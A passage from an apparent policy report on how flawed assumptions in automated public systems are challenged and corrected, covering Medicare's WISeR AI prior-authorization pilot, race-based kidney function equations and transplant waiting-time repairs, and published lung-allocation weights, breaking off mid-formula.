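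WISeR changes who bears the risk while nobody knows whether a treatment is justified, although CMS maintains that it hasn't changed what Medicare covers. Medicare used to pay most bills without a close look, and GAO cites an earlier finding that reviewers checked fewer than 1% of claims by hand. The government therefore bore the cost of any waste. Under WISeR, the risk falls on the patient, who has to wait for a decision.

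*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections that ease his back pain. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later.

The way the companies are paid rests on another assumption. Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the money it saves. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the share at up to 20%, citing allegations by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. A company earns nothing from a refusal that a patient successfully appeals. CMS can also cut a company's pay for slow or inaccurate decisions, but only by 5% to 10%, according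 to EFF's reading of the programme's documents.

A rough calculation shows how much these safeguards change the incentive. Suppose that a company receives 20% of the saving from refusing a $1,000 injection, and that appeals overturn refusals as often as they did in Medicare Advantage in 2024, or 93 times in 1,000:

expected pay for a refusal = 200 × (1 − 0.093) ≈ $181

the same, with the full 10% penalty ≈ $163

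expected pay for an approval = $0

The actual figures could be lower, because doctors can resubmit requests without limit and a company loses its share when it later approves one. But the company still has an incentive to refuse, because it earns money from any refusal that nobody challenges, whether or not the patient needed the injection.

CMS's main protection against bad refusals is that a licensed clinician must make the final decision on each one. That clinician works for a company that profits from refusals, and may be prone to automation bias. How well the protection works in WISeR depends on how long the clinicians spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software, both of which CMS could measure.

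### What the WISeR records revealed

On 29 January, EFF (2026) asked CMS for the programme's contracts, audits and tests for accuracy and bias. It had received no records by 25 March, when it sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal documents. CMS then began releasing the records, and EFF published about 1,000 pages in September. By early November it had about 1,800 pages, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

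CMS wants the companies to answer requests within 72 hours. EFF found that they had missed this limit for many requests in the first months, and that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate is a good reason to check a random sample of decisions, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage, although it doesn't prove that the decisions were bad.

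About a month before the launch, another company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request automatically until the software was. CMS went ahead on schedule. Ohio doctors who used Innovaccer's service later described patients crying in pain while they waited.

CMS was putting pressure on the companies in private. It sent warning letters to four of the six between January and March, and Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article, quotes from them:

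| Company and state | What CMS complained about | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | It blamed technical problems and a late start, and said they hadn't affected clinical review |
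| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusals that raised questions | No written reply in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | An online portal that missed its extended deadline | No written reply in the released records |

The letters are evidence of supervision by CMS, which set deadlines and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. But nearly all its complaints were about late or missing answers. CMS came close to asking whether patients were losing treatment they needed only once, in its question about Virtix's refusals.

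The records also contain little about how the AI systems reach their recommendations, although EFF asked for this. Idaho's formula became public because a judge made the state disclose it to people who had lost money. EFF is suing for access to documents, not to stop WISeR, so the programme would continue even if EFF won completely.

The best evidence of its effect so far comes from Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country to account for nationwide trends. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful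 or necessary, so supporters can present the fall as a success and opponents can present it as a harm. CMS's savings figures won't resolve this disagreement, because avoiding an injection saves the same amount whether or not the patient needed it.

A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State also reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, so they aren't neutral, but the delays they describe are consistent with CMS's own letters.

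### The attempts to repeal or defund WISeR

In December 2025, before WISeR started, four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have sent the programme to Congress first. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to both chambers, which can then use a fast procedure to reject them. CMS had announced WISeR in a published notice without submitting it to Congress. HHS, the parent department of CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance and that the Act doesn't cover guidance.

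On 12 May 2026 GAO rejected that argument. It reasoned that the notice was a rule under the Act because it was an official statement about the future that put a new policy into effect. The Act exempts internal procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders, but GAO decided that WISeR does affect the rights of doctors and patients, since it could change which claims Medicare pays. GAO didn't consider whether the companies' decisions were accurate or their pay was fair, and it couldn't stop the programme.

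Its finding did let opponents use the fast procedure. A resolution against WISeR needed to pass Congress and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It would then have stripped the notice of all legal force and barred CMS from reissuing it in substantially the same form without a new law. Arkansas's agency faced no such barrier. The Senate defeated the resolution 46 to 50, along party lines, on 16 July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

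Some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal spending on WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and the temporary funding law that Congress passed instead did not affect the programme, according to Hanson.

That law expires on 11 December 2026. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package that would combine another temporary extension with the annual defence bill, but negotiators still hadn't published the text. The main dispute in the talks, described in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026), was about the war with Iran. An extension normally continues programmes on their existing terms, so WISeR would continue unless the package included the House committee's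 ban.

Its opponents may have a better chance in the new year. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January. The White House has prepared for a funding extension to 31 March, which would let the new majorities reconsider the conditions attached to spending (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). President Trump would still have to sign the resulting bill. The House passed a bill to speed up prior authorization on 2 December, but it deals with Medicare Advantage (News India Times, *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access*).

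Meanwhile, TechTarget reports that CMS wants WISeR to exempt doctors who consistently follow the rules, which would spare many patients the wait. CMS also plans to expand the programme. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services CMS might add. Each addition would give more companies a stake in WISeR and make more budgets depend on it, so repeal will probably get harder with time.

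### Comparing the routes

| Case | Assumption at stake | How it came to light | From first warning to correction | What the state repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Past spending shows what a person needs | A court made the state disclose its formula | About 5 years, from the 2011 cuts to the 2016 ruling | Protected budgets and promised a new tool |
| Arkansas | Everyone in a category needs the same hours | Patients' complaints, then a lawsuit | 2 years and 4 months | Stopped using the algorithm |
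| Robodebt | Average income proves a debt | Complaints, tribunal decisions and test cases | About 5 years, from the 2014 legal advice | Refunded payments, cancelled debts and agreed compensation |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A small error forfeits the whole benefit | An ombudsman, members of parliament and journalists | A little over 2 years from the ombudsman's report | Allowed smaller repayments and paid compensation |
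| WISeR | Patients should wait while a company checks for waste | Doctors' complaints and released records | No correction yet | Companies report clearing backlogs |

The length of each delay depends on what counts as the first warning. Dutch parents, for example, had been losing whole years of benefit long before the ombudsman wrote about it. But technical difficulty explains little of the delay in any of these cases. The Australian government could have stopped relying on averages with a single instruction, but it took five years because officials didn't want to give one and nobody could make them.

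Lawsuits were the strongest route, since a judge can suspend a rule while the case continues and force an agency to disclose its files. Their effect depends on the legal question. The Arkansas judge asked whether the agency had consulted the public, so the agency could satisfy him by holding a consultation. A change of procedure could not settle the question in Amato's case, which was whether an average can prove a debt. Governments can also avoid an unfavourable ruling by giving one person what she wants, as Masterton found, so lawyers have good reason to bring several cases at once or a class action.

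Audits by an ombudsman or by GAO cost the people affected almost nothing, and auditors can often see internal papers. But auditors usually can't order anyone to stop, and they tend to examine whether an agency followed its procedures. The Dutch data protection authority could go further because the law it enforces already forbade discrimination. Records requests have even less direct force, and are most useful to someone other than the requester, such as a lawyer who needs evidence or a legislator who needs an example.

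A legislature can change the assumption itself without proving that anyone broke the law, so it is the natural route when a rule is harsh but legal. But it needs a majority, which a few thousand disabled people or benefit claimants rarely have. The Dutch parliament had also helped to create the strict regime it later condemned. Public inquiries come last. Courts and officials had already stopped the practices that the Australian and Dutch inquiries investigated, but both inquiries gave victims a public account of what had happened, and the Australian one helped them win more money.

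A challenger has to decide early what change would be enough. CMS has already demanded faster letters and a working portal from WISeR's companies, which would spare patients a good deal of pain but leave the companies' incentive as it is. Opponents who want to change that incentive could ask Congress or CMS to pay the companies for the cost of each review, as Medicare pays its regular contractors, or to treat a request as approved when a company misses the 72-hour limit. Under the second rule, the government would again risk paying for some waste, and a patient like Curry could have his injection if the company missed the deadline.

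## Replacing an assumption in a system that is in use

After a successful challenge, someone still has to change the system while people continue to depend on its results. For about two decades, for example, American laboratories used equations that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients. Specialists agreed on a replacement in 2021. The national transplant system banned the old equations in 2022, and in 2023 it ordered hospitals to restore the waiting time that patients had lost.

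### Why the equation contained race

Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product from muscle, out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly is slow and awkward, so a laboratory usually measures the creatinine in a blood sample and uses an equation to estimate the rate, called the eGFR. A healthy young adult has an eGFR of around 100, and a patient at 20 may soon need dialysis or a transplant.

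The first widely used equation for estimating kidney function, which researchers published in 1999, took account of race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. Black participants in the research tended to have more creatinine in their blood than White participants with the same measured kidney function, so a race term improved the average fit. But the early studies included few Black people, and nobody had shown that muscle explained the difference.

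David Jones, a historian of medicine at Harvard, told The Markup for *Is the patient Black?* (2025) that many race-adjusted tools began as a "well-intentioned progressive effort" to tailor medicine to Black patients. In his view, their designers did not check carefully enough what the tools did in practice.

The race term raised a Black patient's eGFR by 21% in the 1999 equation and by about 16% in its successor (multipliers of 1.210 and 1.159), according to HCPLive (2026), a medical news site. Many laboratory reports printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, and someone had to decide which applied to a patient with one Black parent.

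### How 16% became years of waiting

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for American transplants, and a non-profit organisation, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), has long run it under a federal contract. As Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, sets out, an adult's waiting time for a kidney starts on the earliest of these dates:

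1. the day a hospital registers the patient, if the patient's eGFR is already 20 or below
2. the day after registration when the eGFR falls to 20 or below
3. the day the patient starts regular dialysis

Suppose that a Black patient's eGFR was 22 with the 1.159 multiplier. Without it, the result would have been:

22 ÷ 1.159 ≈ 19

A White patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would get 19 and, unlike the Black patient, could start building up waiting time, which largely determines who is offered a kidney.

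The length of the delay depends on how fast the kidneys fail. With the multiplier, a Black patient reached 20 only when the unadjusted figure had fallen to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. If the unadjusted figure fell by 1.5 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 would take about 1.8 years. That is close to the median delay of 1.9 years that Obayemi and colleagues cite from earlier modelling. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that, among 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease, patients reached 20 sooner when the calculation left out race.

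Some patients lost no waiting time because of the multiplier. A person who learned of the disease only after their kidneys had failed would have started dialysis at once, and their waiting time would have begun that day under either equation.

### Choosing the replacement

A hospital could drop the multiplier without anyone's permission, because its own laboratory did the calculation. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did so in 2017, and the University of Washington's hospitals followed in 2020 after medical students campaigned for it. A patient's eGFR then depended partly on which hospital did the test.

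In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. It drew on 97 experts and patients. Some people saw removing race as an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought it was unscientific to sort patients into two races at all. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation without race that any laboratory could adopt immediately.

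Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, removed the multiplier and recalculated the weight of every remaining term, using data from people whose kidney function had been measured directly. For a 50-year-old man with 3.6 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation gives 21.5 if he is Black and 18.6 if he isn't. The 2021 equation gives 19.7 in both cases. A Black patient therefore reaches the threshold sooner than before, and a White patient reaches it slightly later.

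Inker and colleagues also compared the estimates with measured kidney function in a separate group of people. The table gives the median errors in eGFR points:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

These figures support part of the critics' case. The 2021 equation is about as far off for Black people as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. The difference between the two groups' errors also grew, from 3.2 points to 7.5. However, most participants had much healthier kidneys than a transplant candidate, and an error in points is probably smaller when the eGFR is near 20. All of these equations give only rough estimates for individuals. Inker and colleagues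 counted a result within 30% of the true figure as acceptable, so for someone whose true figure is 20, an acceptable result could be anywhere from 14 to 26.

The choice also depends on which error is worse. An estimate that is too high can delay a referral until the patient is on dialysis, while one that is too low may send someone to a specialist early. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure, so there is a reasonable case for preferring estimates that err on the low side for them. That preference is still a moral judgement, and some White patients are now slightly worse off because of it.

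A second blood marker, cystatin C, depends less on muscle. Equations that use both markers are more accurate, with smaller differences between the groups, and the task force wanted laboratories to offer the test more widely. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee equal waiting times. Elaine Ku and colleagues compared how long Black and White patients would have between qualifying for the waiting list and reaching kidney failure. The new creatinine equation produced more similar times than one based on cystatin C, according to Medical Xpress' *How might eliminating race-based adjustments in estimates of kidney function* (2022), though Ku wanted larger studies to confirm this.

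Doctors also use eGFR to choose drugs and doses, and a lower figure can harm a patient in those decisions. Under American guidance, people with an eGFR below 30 shouldn't take metformin, a common diabetes drug. A Black man of 50 whose eGFR was 32 under the 2009 equation would have about 29 under the 2021 one, so the change that brings him closer to a transplant could also mean he has to stop taking metformin. The lung-function equations had a similarly mixed effect. However, many drug labels rely on an older kidney formula that never included race, and doctors worried about a dose can order a cystatin C test or a direct measurement.

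### Giving back lost waiting time

On 27 July 2022, OPTN banned any eGFR calculation that included race. Hospitals could use whichever race-free equation they preferred. But the ban helped only future patients, because people already on the list kept their old starting dates and OPTN's rules gave them no way to regain lost waiting time.

OPTN's board voted unanimously that December to fix this, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. From 5 January 2023, every kidney transplant programme had a year to tell all its waiting patients about the policy, search the records of its Black patients, apply for corrections and confirm that it had finished. To get a correction, a programme had to document that a patient's eGFR had been above 20 with race in the calculation and would have been 20 or below without it. OPTN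 then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test. It assured patients that their waiting time would not decrease.

Good Morning America reports that one patient, Jazmin Evans, who had been waiting since April 2019, was given a new starting date in 2015. A correction like hers assumes that a hospital would have registered the patient as soon as her eGFR fell to 20, which doesn't always happen, whatever the patient's race. Some people may therefore have been credited with more waiting time than they lost. OPTN could have asked for proof that a doctor would have referred the patient promptly, but hardly anyone could have supplied it.

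The work went slowly at first. By July 2023, halfway through the year, only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed they were finished, though Howell counted 6,103 completed corrections. Staff often searched for old records after hours and at weekends, according to WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney*.

Obayemi and colleagues audited the process at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. UNOS had sent the centre a list of 274 Black patients who were potentially eligible:

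| Result of the review | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 | 40% |
| No qualifying laboratory record available | 104 | 38% |
| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9% |
| No longer on the list | 26 | 9% |
| Had died | 9 | 3% |

The 109 patients gained a median of 1.7 years. The mean was higher, at 2.7 years, because a few gained far more, in one case 21 years. The audit can't show how many of the 104 had lost time, since the missing records were the only evidence. Some had probably never had a test before their kidneys failed. Others may have had one at an emergency department or an independent laboratory whose records Northwestern couldn't see. Obayemi and colleagues also mention reports that some clinics and health systems had deleted their old race-based results, which patients now needed as proof.

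The correction had its own default for missing data, which was to give patients without records no credit. OPTN could instead have given every affected patient without records a standard credit, such as the median of 1.7 years. That would have helped people with poor access to care, who are the least likely to have old test results, but it would also have moved some patients ahead of others without evidence that the equation had delayed them. Obayemi and colleagues prefer to help patients find their records, for example by employing staff to request them from former doctors and dialysis centres.

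### What happened to transplants

OPTN's *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) found that the share of kidney transplants going to Black patients rose from 28.4% in the two years before the 2022 ban to 30.2% in the two years after. Among Black recipients, the share who got a kidney before they needed dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, however. These are the chances of getting a kidney from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list:

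| Patients | Joined in the year before the ban | Joined in the year after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | +3.2 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | +1.2 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | +0.9 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | +3.3 |

The ban wasn't meant to help Asian patients, but they gained as much as Black patients, so something else must have been improving people's chances too. Deaths on the waiting list also fell in every group.

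Studies of the 2023 repair used stronger designs. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) followed 166,099 patients over the 14 months before and after the policy began, and adjusted for age, diagnosis, time on dialysis and other differences. The transplant rate rose for Black patients but not for similar patients of other races. The trend in deaths did not appear to differ between the groups.

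Khazanchi and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a policy and checks whether the rate jumps when the policy starts. According to HealthDay (2026), they studied 181,314 patients and found an immediate increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. The change among all other patients, 0.6, was not statistically significant. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a median of 1.7 extra years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of them had received a kidney.

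In a commentary on the study, L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. That is fair as a description of the groups' transplant rates, but individual patients may wait longer when someone credited with an extra 1.7 years of waiting time moves ahead of them. Hospitals carried out about 11% more kidney transplants in the two years after July 2022 than in the two years before, which probably hid some of this effect. Still, the patients who were overtaken had been ahead partly because of a faulty calculation.

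Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado studied the first year of corrections nationally. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, reports that hospitals corrected 32% of Black patients' listings, and that patients with corrected listings had a significantly higher rate of transplants from deceased donors. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because people with good access to care are more likely both to have old test results and to be ready for surgery. The share of corrected listings also varied between hospitals, and Schold can't tell whether some hospitals searched harder or had more patients who qualified.

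### Lawsuits over the old equation and over the use of race

People who became too ill for surgery before they received extra waiting time don't benefit from it. A Black veteran named Holt alleges that three hospitals took him off their lists as his health declined, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Georgia let his discrimination claim against UNOS proceed in February 2026.

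At least ten people have sued UNOS over the equation since 2023, according to the news organisation Word In Black (2026). In *Anthony Randall v. United Network*, a California case that also names the hospital Cedars-Sinai, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Randall had described discrimination clearly enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether UNOS had discriminated. The judge dismissed as moot his request for an order to change the policy. By February 2026 the court was considering whether he could represent other patients, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

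*Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* (Riley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 UNOS asked a court to dismiss one of the proposed class actions, arguing that its policy had been "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores. The defence shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility for a built-in assumption. Researchers wrote the equation, laboratories ran it, and OPTN set the threshold of 20 that turned a small difference in the result into years of waiting. Each could blame the others, like the clinic's manager and its software supplier. But OPTN banned the equation in 2022, so it could probably have done so earlier.

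Conservative groups have also challenged the use of race in transplant policy, but they object to measures meant to promote equity. America First Legal attacked a federal payment programme that asked hospitals to consider equity in transplant care, and in July 2025 it sued for government records on the subject. The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, reports that CMS stated in a new 2026 rule for the programme that allocation "should not be made on the basis of race".

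That dispute concerns the payment programme, but the same argument could be made against the waiting-time repair, because hospitals reviewed only Black patients' records. OPTN has a good answer. The old equation raised only Black patients' results, so only they could have lost waiting time because of the multiplier, and each of them still needed a test result to prove the loss.

### Removing race from the donor-kidney score

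American hospitals also score each donated kidney by how long it is likely to last. The score, called the Kidney Donor Profile Index, runs from 0% to 100%, and lower is better. Until October 2024, a kidney from a Black donor got a worse score than an otherwise identical kidney from a donor of another race. Surgeons tend to turn down kidneys with bad scores, so some kidneys from Black donors may have gone unused as a result.

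OPTN removed race from the score because it is a poor stand-in for genetic differences between donors. Some variants of a gene called APOL1, which are more common in people with recent African ancestry, seem to shorten a transplanted kidney's life, but most Black donors don't have the high-risk combination. OPTN removed hepatitis C at the same time because modern drugs can cure the infection. Statisticians refitted the formula with data on transplants from 2018 to 2021, replacing data from 1995 to 2005.

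*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the year before the change with the year after. The number of Black donors' kidneys in the best band (0% to 20%) rose from 300 to 711, and the number in the worst band (above 85%) fell from 1,519 to 770. The share of Black donors' kidneys that hospitals used rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while the share of other donors' kidneys they used rose less, from 70.1% to 72.1%.

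Yet within each band, hospitals used a smaller share of Black donors' kidneys than before. In the large middle band, from 35% to 85%, the share fell from 78.9% to 72.6%. The overall rate still rose because many kidneys had moved into better bands, where surgeons accept more of them. If the rates within the bands had stayed the same, the new scores would have raised the use of Black donors' kidneys to about 76%. The actual increase was about half as large.

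He and colleagues suggest that surgeons may still be judging these kidneys by the old standard. It is also possible that surgeons always relied on other information, such as the donor's medical history and the look of the organ, so a better score changed their decisions only in some cases. The data can't separate these explanations. Either way, changing a score may have less effect than its designers expect when people can still use their own judgement.

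### A procedure for replacing an assumption

Many other medical tools could go through a similar process. The Markup cites a count from March 2025 in which 42 risk calculators, 15 medications and five medical devices still involved race or ethnicity in some way. An institution that wants to replace an assumption can work through these steps:

1. **List everything that uses the result.** For eGFR, the list includes transplant referral, drug doses and the choice of living donors. Someone should note who gains and who loses in each use. If necessary, different uses can have different tests or thresholds.

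2. **Choose the replacement by comparing real options on old cases.** Deleting the disputed term is one option and refitting the whole formula is another, and they can give quite different results. The comparison should include the size and direction of the errors for each group. The people who choose should record which errors they decided to accept and why, so that a later reviewer can reopen the question.

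3. **Set one date for everyone, and save the old results first.** Without a common date, a patient's result depends on which hospital does the test. The institution should keep the old figures and the data behind them, marked as out of date, because people may need them to prove that they lost something.

4. **Repair past cases.** The institution should search for the people affected instead of waiting for them to apply, and decide in advance what happens when records are missing. It also needs to pay for the staff time and set interim deadlines, since most programmes will otherwise finish late in the year. For people whom a correction can no longer help, such as a patient who is now too ill for surgery, it should consider compensation.

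5. **Monitor the people who were missed as well as those who were helped.** Useful figures include the share of affected people who received a correction, the reasons others didn't, and the differences between sites. Outcomes need a comparison group, because the chances of a transplant were rising for other patients too.

Suppose the clinic's manager decides to stop counting visits as a sign of need. The insurer and the regional health office both use the scores, so they have to agree on a starting date. The supplier then tests two or three new formulas on last year's patients. Once the clinic has chosen one, it rescores everyone it turned away in the past few years, and a nurse phones those who would now qualify, starting with the woman who scored 57. Patients whose records are too thin to rescore also get a call, since they may be the ones who stopped coming. Six months later, the manager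 checks how many of these patients the nurses reached.

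## Designing systems whose assumptions can be changed

To stop counting visits, the clinic's manager had to trace a forgotten setting, negotiate with an insurer and search old records for patients the clinic had wrongly turned away. She could have avoided much of this work if the people who bought the software had expected its assumptions to change.

### Six choices for a buyer or builder

A buyer or builder meets these choices in roughly this order:

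1. **Keep a written register of value choices, with a named owner for each.** The clinic's entry for its threshold might record that one missed patient counts as four wasted places, and that the practice manager chose this after asking nurses and patients. The main cost is staff time. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, recommend adding an ethicist to the development team from the start, which also costs a salary, and agreeing early on who decides when ethicist and developer disagree. A register fails when the owner is a committee or has left. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, which is about software that talks to patients, warns that building ethics into a design can blur responsibility unless a particular person stays answerable.

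2. **Keep the parameters apart from the code.** If weights and thresholds are in a settings file, staff can change 60 to 55 without a programmer. The supplier has to test the software at many settings, which costs more than testing one. Someone could also change a setting quietly, so the software should log every edit and require a second person's approval. A language model has no such file. A clinic could have the model summarise patients' notes and leave the ranking to a published formula, though the model would still decide what to put in the summaries.

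3. **Put audit, data-access and exit rights in the contract.** The clinic should be able to test the system on its own cases, hear about updates in advance and leave with its data in a usable format. Some suppliers will charge more or refuse to bid. These rights are worth little if nobody uses them, so the clinic should try exporting its data once a year. Caputo proposes that some updates to a government agency's AI should count as amendments to the rule it applies, and so require a new public process. A contract could likewise require the clinic's consent to any update that changes more than an agreed share of answers on its test cases.

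4. **Store enough to recalculate past cases.** That means the inputs, the software version, the settings and the result, for people the system turned away as well as those it selected. American kidney patients regained 51,061 years of waiting time in total, according to HealthDay, but only where old laboratory records survived. Storage costs money, and a leak does more harm when there is more to leak. The records are also of limited use if nobody can still run the old version.

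5. **Set a date on which the rule lapses unless someone renews it.** People can postpone an ordinary review for years, but they can't ignore an expiry date. Someone has to gather evidence before each date, and staff can't plan with confidence beyond it. Renewal can become a habit, as when the US Congress repeatedly extended two temporary surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act before they lapsed in 2020. The clause should also specify what replaces the rule if it lapses, since a clinic with no threshold can't run its programme.

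6. **Keep staff who can decide without the system.** If five nurses each assess 20 old records every three months with the scores hidden, at 15 minutes a record, the clinic spends 25 hours of their time. The exercise fails if the nurses treat it as a formality. If they take it seriously, their disagreements with the score show which entries in the register to reconsider.

### The published weights for donor lungs

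The American system for allocating donor lungs has several of these features. Until 2023, OPTN sorted patients into groups by criteria such as blood type and distance from the donor, and considered medical need only within each group. OPTN's *Request for Feedback* describes three patients at similar distances from a donor, one of whom comes last because of a zone boundary, however urgent that patient's case is.

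In March 2023 OPTN replaced the groups with a Composite Allocation Score out of 100. As OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains, each patient gets a rating from 0 to 1 on every attribute, and the software multiplies each rating by a published weight and adds up the results. OPTN changed the weights in May 2026, and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both sets:

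| Attribute | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.89 |
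| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Anyone can work out the moral assumptions in these numbers. Under the 2023 weights, for example, a patient who registered before turning 18 got 20 points. An adult could get as many points for urgency only if doctors expected them to live about 24 days of the next year without a transplant.

OPTN consulted people in several ways before it set the original weights. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* worked out how much weight the old policy had implicitly given each factor, so that people could compare those weights with the ones they wanted. The lung committee also explored the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare goals two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. Maryam Valapour and colleagues then simulated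 how different weights for urgency, survival and distance would affect deaths and transplant hospitals. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) presented a public dashboard where people could alter the weights and watch the order of patients change. OPTN also took public comments before its board considered the policy in December 2021.

The results so far are mixed. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, finds that access seems to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with many antibodies. Patients with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors, are still at a disadvantage.

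### How the weights changed in 2026

Normally a committee of specialists and patients drafts a change, the public comments on it, and the board votes. OPTN adjusted the score in September 2023 to help patients with blood type O. The 2026 change was far more controversial, because the board voted before the public had commented.

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that the organisations that distribute organs were increasingly skipping patients on the lung list. The increase coincided with the introduction of the new score. HRSA had good reason to worry, since publishing the weights does not protect patients if these organisations ignore the ranking. The board asked the lung committee to make the list easier to follow, with fewer hospitals near the top and shorter journeys.

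The committee considered raising the weight on distance to 15 and reducing the points for hospitals more than 400 nautical miles away. In simulations, this shortened the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and cut the number of hospitals among the top 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Short patients and children might get slightly fewer transplants. OPTN's (2025) summary of the committee's 17 November meeting also records that patients had recently been skipped less often. Twelve members recommended no change while they monitored the trend. When the vice chair asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change, nine picked the 15-weight option and three abstained.

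Three days later the board adopted it as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2, according to the board's meeting summary (OPTN, 2025). Its resolution allowed public comment after the change took effect and made the change expire after 12 months unless the board adopted, amended or replaced it. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, so they should lapse in May 2027 if the board does nothing.

The emergency procedure is hard to justify on timing alone. OPTN took 24 weeks to put the change into effect, and at the same meeting the board planned a 30-day comment period for a different policy. The board could probably have asked the public about the lung weights without delaying the change.

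### Two patients change places

Suppose a lung suits two adults equally well. A woman with blood type O is at a hospital 800 nautical miles from the donor, and doctors expect her to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant. A man with blood type A is 40 nautical miles from the donor, and doctors expect him to live 300 days of that year without one. They expect each of them to live 1,460 days of the five years after surgery, and neither patient gets points for any other attribute.

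OPTN's formula gives extra weight to differences between the most urgent patients:

urgency rating = (25^(1 − days ÷ 365) − 1) ÷ 24

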